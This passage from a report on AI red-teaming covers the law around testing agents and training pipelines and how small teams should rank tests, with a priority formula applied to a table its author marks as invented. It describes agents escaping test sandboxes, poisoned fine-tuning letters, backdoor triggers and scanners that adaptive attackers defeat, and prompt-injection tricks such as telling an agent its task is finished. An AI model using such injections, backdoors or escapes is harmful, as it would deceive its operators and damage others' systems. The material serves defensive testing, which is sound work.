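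Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that a company could be reckless if it tells a capable model to exploit software flaws, turns off the safeguards and leaves some connection to outside networks. They say the offence of reckless damage would then apply. That offence requires only recklessness about the damage, but the access must still be intentional. Their theory therefore works only if a court treats the decision to run the test as a decision to access whatever systems the agent accessed.

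Their two precedents don't go that far. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread across university, government and military computers and caused damage without further direction from him. In 2021 a court allowed a claim against Porsche over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged a car's system. Morris deliberately released his program onto a network, and Porsche meant its update to reach the car. A company that tried to keep its agent in a sealed environment has a better defence than either, though a weaker one if it never checked that the environment was sealed.

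It also gets weaker each time an agent escapes. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first company could say it hadn't known that this might happen. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) adds that courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so a company can't protect itself by refusing to look at what its agents do. But knowing that agents sometimes escape is not the same as intending to enter a particular company's database, so Kajunju's argument seems more likely to succeed on recklessness than on access.

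Alston & Bird distinguishes between a user who orders an agent to hack, one who gives it a vague goal, and one whose agent does something nobody could have expected. An instruction such as "get the letters past the checks by any means" would put the insurer's red team in the second group, where liability depends on how foreseeable the break-in was. Explicit prohibitions and a tested network block would make a break-in less foreseeable, so it would be harder to hold the team liable.

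President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. Cohen and colleagues think companies now face criminal and civil exposure that didn't exist a few months earlier. Alston & Bird say the order doesn't expand the statute, and they are right, because a president can't change the elements of a crime by order. The order may make prosecutors more willing to bring cases, but its example involving agents concerns data that someone later uses for an unlawful purpose, which doesn't fit a test that went wrong very well.

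On 3 December 2026 the Justice Department issued nine pages of guidance on companies' use of AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the department doesn't intend to be a "general regulator" of the technology, but expects companies to have rigorous internal controls and to detect and fix problems quickly.

Victims of an escaped agent may have better prospects in civil court, though perhaps not under the CFAA, which doesn't allow suits over negligent software design. State law may be more useful. California's hacking statute also covers anyone who knowingly and without permission "causes to be accessed" a computer. That sounds closer to what an agent's operator does, although the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's claim under that statute as well. Alston & Bird also describes a recent California law that generally stops defendants from escaping civil liability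 solely because an AI system acted autonomously.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document each decision to lower a safeguard, including the risks they considered, the containment they relied on and who approved it. The insurer should do this, but the record will help only if the decisions were sensible. If an email warned that nobody had tested the network block and someone approved the start anyway, those records would be the plaintiff's strongest evidence.

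Sokhansanj (2026) suggests in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that Congress may eventually have to deal with the problem of intent. Bailey doubts that amending the CFAA would help much, because such laws are supposed to apply to every technology alike.

### Britain and the European Union

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also separates access from damage. Unauthorised access carries up to two years in prison. A second offence, with a maximum of ten years, covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair, or is reckless about impairing, a computer, a program or the reliability of data. This offence doesn't require a break-in, so a prosecutor could try to apply it to poisoning. The offender must know that the act is unauthorised, so a case over an escaped agent would be about as hard to prosecute as in the United States.

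The Act has no defence for good-faith research. In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, the UK's security minister, said the government was looking to create one for people who find and report vulnerabilities, subject to safeguards. Unless such a defence is in force, a tester in Britain should rely on the owner's written consent.

EU countries have their own hacking laws, based on a 2013 directive. The directive requires them to criminalise intentional interference with data. They must also criminalise intentional access without right, but the offence only has to cover cases that are not minor and in which the offender gets past a security measure. A researcher who opens an unprotected folder may therefore be breaking the law in one country but not in another. Belgium lets researchers look for flaws without prior permission under strict conditions, including reporting promptly and doing no more than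 necessary. Portugal introduced a similar exemption in December 2025. A team whose target has servers in several countries can't assume that the most generous law will apply.

The EU's AI Act goes further and requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone that date to December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring and pricing life and health insurance. A travel insurer's tool for drafting replies to claims is probably not among them, though it would be worth checking with a lawyer if the policy pays medical bills.

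Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to carry out and document adversarial testing, and to secure both the model and the infrastructure it runs on. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act gives the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 17 times the estimate for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

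Neither set of rules expressly requires anyone to red-team a training pipeline. A provider might try to meet the adversarial testing duty with prompts alone, and show that it protects its data by describing its controls. But it would be hard to demonstrate that a measure detects poisoning without testing it against actual poisoning, so the duty on high-risk systems gives developers a good reason to run such tests on a replica of the pipeline.

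### Personal data and illegal material

Even inside a replica, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how the insurer may use its claim letters, which contain specially protected medical details. The insurer needs a legal basis for using the letters in a test, must use no more personal data than the test requires, and needs a contract that limits what the red team may do with the data. Removing customers' names may not make the letters anonymous, since a rare illness and a travel date could still identify someone. Invented letters avoid most of these problems, but they must resemble the real ones closely enough for the test result to be meaningful.

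The GDPR also gives the insurer a reason to test, because it requires organisations to have, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing the security measures that protect personal data. If a test exposes real letters to someone who shouldn't see them, the insurer may have to notify the regulator within 72 hours.

A model trained on personal data may contain some of it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in 2024 that developers can't assume such models are anonymous. A replica fine-tuned on real letters may therefore need the same protection as the letters, which is another reason to destroy the test checkpoints.

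Some red teams also check whether they can identify people in supposedly anonymous data. In the UK, knowingly or recklessly identifying them is an offence without the consent of the organisation responsible for the data. The law provides a defence for people who are testing how well the anonymisation works. They must act in the public interest, intend no harm, and notify the regulator or the organisation, within 72 hours if feasible. This is one of the few statutory protections that apply directly to testing a dataset.

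Sexual images of children are the most serious hazard in a dataset taken from the web. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected entries in LAION-5B, a public list of links to images, and outside parties confirmed about a thousand of them. He compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse material and left verification to organisations legally authorised to handle such material. LAION withdrew the dataset and later released a cleaned version.

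Red teams need to work in a similar way, because US law has no general research exception for possessing these images. It offers a narrow defence to someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, without showing them to anyone else. A team that examines scraped images should screen them by fingerprint before anyone opens a file. If a file matches, the testers should stop without copying it and call the lawyer whose number is in the scope.

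## Where practitioners say limited effort should go

The travel insurer can legally test almost anything it owns, but its red team is small and has only four weeks. Practitioners disagree about what such a client should test first, partly because they have different clients in mind. A company that rents a model has different things to lose than one that trains its own.

### Staff, time and money

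For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with people who do. They used two interviews to refine their questions and the other 15 for the formal study. Of the 13 people whose team size the paper lists, ten worked in teams of ten or fewer. More than half of the participants had been red-teaming for less than a year. The defenders usually had more people and more authority. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

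Testing also came late. Eleven interviewees described tests that began after developers had built the software, and four described tests just before release. Fixing a serious flaw at that stage can delay the launch, so managers have a reason not to want testers to find one. One team testing weather-prediction software found that testers could pause the sensors feeding the AI system. The defenders could not fix the flaw, and managers ordered the testers to stop. Another tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the defenders ought to win.

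Regulation sometimes narrowed the work further. One expert tested a government chatbot by trying to make it produce sensitive terms from a list of four to five thousand. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because it expected regulators to pursue only the worst.

The interviewees were a few people in one country, recruited partly through one another, who mostly tested for harmful content. Their accounts can't establish how common such pressure is and provide little evidence about pipeline tests. But a pipeline team also reports to managers with a launch date, and the problems it finds can be even more expensive to fix.

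Few published sources give prices. In *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* (2025), the research firm Forrester tells clients to expect to pay $25,000 for basic automated testing and up to $200,000 for a full-stack assessment, which covers infrastructure as well as the model. It adds that infrastructure and build pipelines often go untested because of the cost. These prices seem to be for tests of applications, so a client that wants poisoning tests would probably also have to pay for training compute. Forrester sells the full report behind these figures.

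Even well-funded teams lack some skills. Microsoft acknowledges in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* that no single internal team has all the languages, regional knowledge and specialist expertise that the riskiest failures require. It has funded 18 university labs and is recruiting outside specialists, which few of its customers could do.

Automation could relieve some of the shortage. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe an agent that takes a goal in plain language, chooses attacks, runs them and writes up the results. In about three hours, it ran 674 attacks on Llama Scout, a Meta model, for 68 harmful goals, and the operator wrote no code. Dheekonda and colleagues say testers otherwise spend weeks assembling the software for such a campaign.

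The three-hour figure is more credible than the figure of weeks, because Dheekonda and colleagues didn't time anyone doing the same job by hand. They also didn't compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. They say a comprehensive engagement would take days, since this one used only a few kinds of attack. All three work at Dreadnode, which makes the agent.

Their headline success rate of 85% is also too high. It matches the 573 results the software logged as findings, but only 401 attacks fully succeeded and 20 partly succeeded, which leaves 152 findings unexplained. The software rated exactly 152 as low severity, so it apparently counted that many refusals as successes. Without those 152, the rate is 62%.

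Someone has to check the findings for errors like this, and at two minutes each, reviewing all 573 would take one person 19 hours, more than six times as long as the attacks took. The review is especially important because the same language model wrote the attacks and judged the replies. Eleven of Ren and colleagues' 15 interviewees had high hopes for automated tools but avoided the ones available, and some described them as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. The interviews predate Dreadnode's published results, so some interviewees may think better of newer tools.

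Dreadnode's agent mostly saves time that would otherwise be spent writing attack code for a finished model. The insurer's pipeline team needs much of its four weeks to copy systems, get permission and agree on what counts as a miss, and the agent did none of that work in its trial.

### Accounts, permissions and connected systems

In *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths*, Van Tuyl (2026) recommends testing the systems around AI models, mainly because most companies don't build the models themselves. A typical client connects a chatbot to somebody else's model, then lets the chatbot read documents, email or customer records. Each connection needs an account or a token, a digital key that lets software act on someone's behalf. An intruder who takes over the chatbot may be able to use all of these accounts and tokens. Van Tuyl therefore wants clients to list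 them, find out what each can read and do, and trace where an intruder could go next.

His main example is a break-in involving Drift, a Salesloft chatbot. The intruders compromised one system, stole tokens, and used them to reach other systems that held sensitive data. They didn't need an attack specific to AI. He also cites an attack involving Cline, an AI coding tool, that combined hidden instructions with weaknesses in the software supply chain. This case is closer to a training pipeline, because developers increasingly let such tools edit their code. If a tool reads text from strangers and can edit the training code, a stranger may be able to use it to change that code.

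Bullwinkel and colleagues draw on more experience, with over 80 operations at Microsoft by October 2024. They found that simple methods often worked as well as attacks that use a model's internal calculations, and sometimes better. In one operation, testers found that an AI video service used an outdated component, which could have let an attacker access internal systems with a specially made video file. The same flaw could have appeared in a video service without AI. The service's engineers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

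In *AI Red Teaming Explained by AI Red Teamers*, Stephens likewise describes most findings as familiar security flaws that attackers can now reach through a conversation. He says a tester may be able to get another customer's date of birth from a badly designed application just by asking for it.

Flaws of this kind are also worth finding because engineers know how to fix them. They can remove a permission in an afternoon and check that it is gone, whereas nobody can do that with a model's tendency to follow hidden instructions.

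This evidence comes from people whose job is to look for such flaws, which weakens it. Van Tuyl's employer, SpecterOps, sells this kind of testing. Stephens runs a security consultancy and wrote his article for HackerOne, which also sells testing. Neither gives a count of findings by type, so "most" is an impression. Microsoft's team works on its own company's products, and Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testing for weaknesses in the model as well as in the software around it.

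A review of permissions would also miss the attacker in the insurer's scope, whose login at the data vendor would look normal. The review could limit what else the attacker reached, but someone would still have to test whether the intake checks catch the altered letters.

### Misuse of the model

The best reason for a developer to test misuse first is that a model that will help criminals endangers people who have never used it, whereas a company that gives its chatbot too many permissions mostly endangers itself and its customers. The danger from misuse has grown with the models' abilities. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) notes that AI models could complete 9% of UK AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later. It also cites an attack on about thirty organisations, which Anthropic disclosed in November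 2025, in which a state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool to do an estimated 80% to 90% of the work.

In September 2026, Oathout and colleagues gave six models 1,849 human-written prompts, each asking for help with some part of a cyberattack. Another model judged whether each reply was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst model, an open-weight one, gave replies that met both criteria to about 810 prompts (44%). Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two gave fewer than 19 such replies each. Developers can evidently make models that refuse most of these requests, though the comparison doesn't show how much red-teaming contributed.

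Their scoring method would also help other testers. Graders first judge what the user asked for, without seeing the reply, because a dangerous reply can make an innocent question look suspicious. They then judge how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm. For example, they rate a working vulnerability scanner as a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure, since most people who ask about security are defenders, developers or students.

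Attackers can switch models, as Oathout and colleagues note when they warn against refusing too much. If an open-weight model answers 44% of harmful requests, reducing a closed model's rate from 1% to zero may prevent little harm, unless the closed model is much better at hacking. They tested single prompts, although they recommend testing models as agents that write and run code, so the percentages may not hold for those more dangerous uses.

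Oathout and colleagues work for Scale AI, which sells misuse testing to AI developers, businesses and governments. They don't claim that misuse testing should come before other kinds. It probably shouldn't for the insurer, because a criminal who wants hacking advice doesn't need to get it from a tool that drafts replies to insurance claims, and the insurer could restrict the tool to claims. But the insurer downloaded an open-weight model, so it shouldn't assume that the model will refuse what a commercial one would.

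### Design and data before building

Majumdar and colleagues think all of this testing starts too late. They base their seven-stage framework on the argument that decisions people make before anyone writes code can cause a system to fail. They want managers, lawyers and subject experts to ask what the organisation did, or failed to do, that could make the system fail in real use. Technical testers should then use the answers to guide their work, and the organisation should use the testers' findings to reconsider the risks.

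The cost argument is persuasive. At the design stage, someone at the insurer might have asked why one vendor employee could alter 250 letters without a colleague seeing the changes. The insurer could then have required a second reviewer in the vendor's contract. Now it is paying a red team to find out whether it needs stronger checks, and if it does, it will have to renegotiate the contract or build its own.

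Majumdar and colleagues haven't tested the framework, but Ren and colleagues' interviews support it indirectly. Testers who arrived at the end met the most resistance when they found flaws in a system's basic design. Forrester also recommends attacking prototypes. A successful attack on a prototype can reveal a design flaw and help justify a larger test, although it doesn't give a full picture of the risk.

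People reviewing a design, however, can only examine what they believe the system will be. Anyone reviewing the design of Anthropic's hacking tests before July 2026 would have read that the tests had no internet access, but trying to connect would have shown that they did.

A review across the whole organisation also takes more coordination than hiring a few testers. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that it needs cooperation between departments, standard ways of reporting flaws, and software that doesn't yet exist for tracking weaknesses across a system. Majumdar works at an AI company, Vijil, and at the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. This position has the least direct evidence of the four, but a small version of the review takes so little time that less evidence is needed to justify it. The insurer could hold a two-hour meeting before its next project and see whether it produces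 anything useful.

### Training data and model files

If someone tampers with a base model, every product built on it may be affected. A developer that supplies 200 companies could pass one altered checkpoint to all of them, and each might test its own application carefully without detecting the change. Much of the recent evidence for spending more on data and model files comes from Microsoft's AI red team, including its experiments on poisoned coding agents and edited neurons, though the team has not proposed how companies should divide their budgets.

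The same team has looked for signs that could expose a backdoor, and Microsoft describes three. First, when the trigger appears, the model concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less varied. Second, backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them and can be induced to repeat fragments. Third, part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so a searcher doesn't have to guess the whole phrase. Microsoft's scanner extracts memorised text from a model, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how strongly they produce these signs.

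The scanner needs the model's weights but no further training, so a company like the insurer could run it on the model it downloaded. It works best when the backdoor always produces the same response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a harder test, in which six backdoored models wrote insecure code that varied from one reply to the next. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of them. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

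Other methods are improving too. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one that turned up phrases resembling the triggers of known backdoors, although none of the phrases set the backdoors off. A defender might therefore get a useful clue from a model that never misbehaves during the search. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that reads only the weights, without running the model. It identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors that the researchers tested in small models. It failed in all 16 cases where the attacker knew the method and adapted to it. A scan that finds no backdoor is therefore weakest as evidence when the attacker is most capable.

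Detection is only useful if the owner can act on it. AI News notes that Microsoft's scanner can't repair a model, so the main remedy is to discard the model. The insurer would lose little, because it can fine-tune another copy in under an hour if it has a clean base model, but a developer might lose months of training. *Compositional Threat Analysis* mentions a specialised form of training that made backdoors easier to remove without knowing the trigger, though this method doesn't guarantee removal.

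The main argument against putting data and model files first is that attackers seem to target other things. The intruders in Microsoft's three August cases mainly wanted keys and computing power, and Microsoft hasn't seen an attacker use its neuron-editing technique. The lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring, because a successful backdoor would be hard to notice. It is still a reason to be wary of spending most of a small budget on data and model files while old accounts and exposed keys go unchecked. Microsoft also has a commercial interest, since it hosts models for customers and sells security products.

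### Findings depend on where people look

The four groups can't settle their disagreement by comparing lists of findings, because they look for different things. SpecterOps examines accounts and finds ones with too many permissions, while Scale AI sends requests for attack code and counts the harmful replies. None of the evidence above comes from testing one system in all four ways, so it can't show which approach would have found the most serious weakness.

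Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, see a similar bias in tests of model behaviour. They interviewed 22 practitioners who build or evaluate collections of attack prompts, and argue that red-teaming tends to cover risks that are easy to measure, matter to regulators or have caused public controversy. They also argue that practitioners often overlook who will use the model and in what setting. Tampering with a fine-tuning set meets few of the conditions for attention, because it is hard to measure and no famous case has prompted anyone to look for it.

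Even within one kind of test, the number of successful attacks can mislead. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied prompt injections, which are hidden instructions in material that an agent reads. Developers often let an automated tool attack an agent, keep all the injections that work, and train the agent to resist them. *PIPETTE* compared two such tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. The researchers trained agents on each tool's successful injections, then tested them with three attacks that neither tool had supplied. The table shows how many of 40 test tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked.

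| Model and training method | RL-Hammer collection | Hijacked afterwards | PISmith collection | Hijacked afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 4,282 | 11 | 7,132 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 4,282 | 6 | 7,132 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 1,671 | 10 | 1,783 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 1,671 | 6 | 1,783 | 8 |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but two of those three differences are only one or two tasks and could easily be chance. Zorz (2026) adds in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already beaten an unprotected model on them. The results are good evidence that a larger collection doesn't reliably give a better defence, but much weaker evidence that it gives a worse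 one.

He and his colleagues think the tools kept repeating themselves. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it can earn more rewards by reusing that trick on other tasks. Both tools had features meant to encourage variety, but these responded to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had already seen it satisfy such a check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

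To test this explanation, He and colleagues sorted the successful attacks by strategy and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the strategies in each collection accounted for a separate set of attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen and 0.35 for Llama while its collection kept growing. PISmith's score stopped rising after the first two of nine intervals. PIPETTE, which He and colleagues built to reward new strategies, reached about 0.60 and 0.77 respectively. The comparison somewhat favours PIPETTE because its reward uses the same kind of score, which a language model assigns.

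A buyer should therefore ask a testing company how many different methods it tried, as well as how many attacks succeeded. Dheekonda and colleagues' 674 attacks came from three attack methods and four ways of disguising a request. The insurer's test of 59 tampered deliveries could also lack variety. If the red team reworded one trick 59 times and the checks caught every version, the head of data would know that the checks catch that trick, but she would not have the 95% assurance she asked for.

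### A rule for ranking tests

A client can compare very different tests with a simple calculation:

priority = (chance of attack × loss × chance of a fix) ÷ cost of the test

The chance of attack is the probability that someone will successfully exploit this kind of weakness within a year. The loss is what a successful attack would cost. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the possible harm and working backwards to the attack, and estimating the loss forces a client to do so. The formula includes the chance of a fix because a finding prevents no loss if nobody acts on it, as with the flaw in the weather software. The cost includes staff time and compute.

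The table applies the rule to a company that uses a model through an API (a connection to a model that the provider runs), a company that fine-tunes models, and a frontier developer. **Every figure in it is invented.** For the design review, "attack" means any failure that a better design would have prevented.

| Company | What it tests | Chance of attack per year | Loss | Chance of a fix | Cost | Priority |
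|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API user | Access and connected systems | 10% | $2 million | 80% | $40,000 | 4.0 |
| API user | Design and data plans | 5% | $1 million | 60% | $10,000 | 3.0 |
| API user | Model behaviour and misuse | 20% | $200,000 | 50% | $25,000 | 0.8 |
| API user | Training data and model files | 1% | $1 million | 5% | $50,000 | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuner | Training data and model files | 5% | $5 million | 80% | $50,000 | 4.0 |
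| Fine-tuner | Access and connected systems | 10% | $2 million | 80% | $50,000 | 3.2 |
| Fine-tuner | Design and data plans | 10% | $1 million | 50% | $20,000 | 2.5 |
| Fine-tuner | Model behaviour and misuse | 15% | $400,000 | 50% | $30,000 | 1.0 |
| Frontier developer | Model behaviour and misuse | 50% | $1 billion | 40% | $3 million | 66.7 |
| Frontier developer | Access and connected systems | 30% | $500 million | 70% | $2 million | 52.5 |
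| Frontier developer | Training data and model files | 5% | $2 billion | 50% | $1 million | 50.0 |
| Frontier developer | Design and data plans | 10% | $500 million | 30% | $500,000 | 30.0 |

For the API user's access test, the priority is 0.10 × $2 million × 0.80, or $160,000, divided by the test's $40,000 cost, which gives 4. If the test finds the weakness, each dollar spent on it therefore prevents an expected loss of four dollars a year. A priority below 1 means that the test costs more than it saves in a year.

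The API user starts with access, as Van Tuyl would advise. It can't inspect or repair the provider's weights, and its only remedy for a backdoor is to change providers, so testing for one is close to worthless. The fine-tuner controls its own data and can retrain cheaply, so data and model files move from last priority to first. The frontier developer starts with misuse because its model could harm so many people.

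Some of these rankings could easily change. The fine-tuner should test its data first only if the chance of an attack on the data is above 4% a year. At exactly 4%, the data test's priority falls to 3.2, the same as the access test's. Nobody has good figures for how often such attacks succeed. The two tests also overlap, because an intruder with a stolen key could alter the training data. If fixing the access problems also prevented half of the expected loss from data attacks, worth another $100,000 a year, the access test's priority would rise to 5.2 and put it first.

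The frontier developer's order of priorities depends on whose losses it counts. If it ignored harm to outsiders and put its own loss from misuse at $100 million, the priority of misuse testing would fall from 66.7 to 6.7, the lowest of the four. A developer could use this formula to justify neglecting harm to others, so it should state whose losses it has included. The cost of its data test assumes small replicas. If it used full-sized training runs at an invented cost of $50 million, the test's priority would fall to 1.

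Cheaper testing can also change the order. If automation cut the cost of the API user's behaviour test from $25,000 to $5,000, the test's priority would rise from 0.8 to 4.0, the same as that of access. The $5,000 would have to include the time people spend checking the results.

The rule also leaves out the chance that a test will find the weakness, which matters a lot for backdoors. A client can multiply each priority by its estimate of that chance. If the fine-tuner thinks its access test is 90% likely to find a weakness and its data test 60% likely, the priorities become 2.9 and 2.4, and access comes first again. If the data test covers only one trick, the 60% estimate should be much lower.

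These guesses are too rough for the difference between 3.2 and 4.0 to mean much, but 4.0 would stay well above 0.01 under almost any change to the figures. The fine-tuner could reasonably do its top two tests for $100,000. It should also repeat the calculation after each fix. If better intake checks reduced the chance of a data attack from 5% to 1%, the priority of testing the data again would drop to 0.8, and the next $20,000 would be better spent on the design review.
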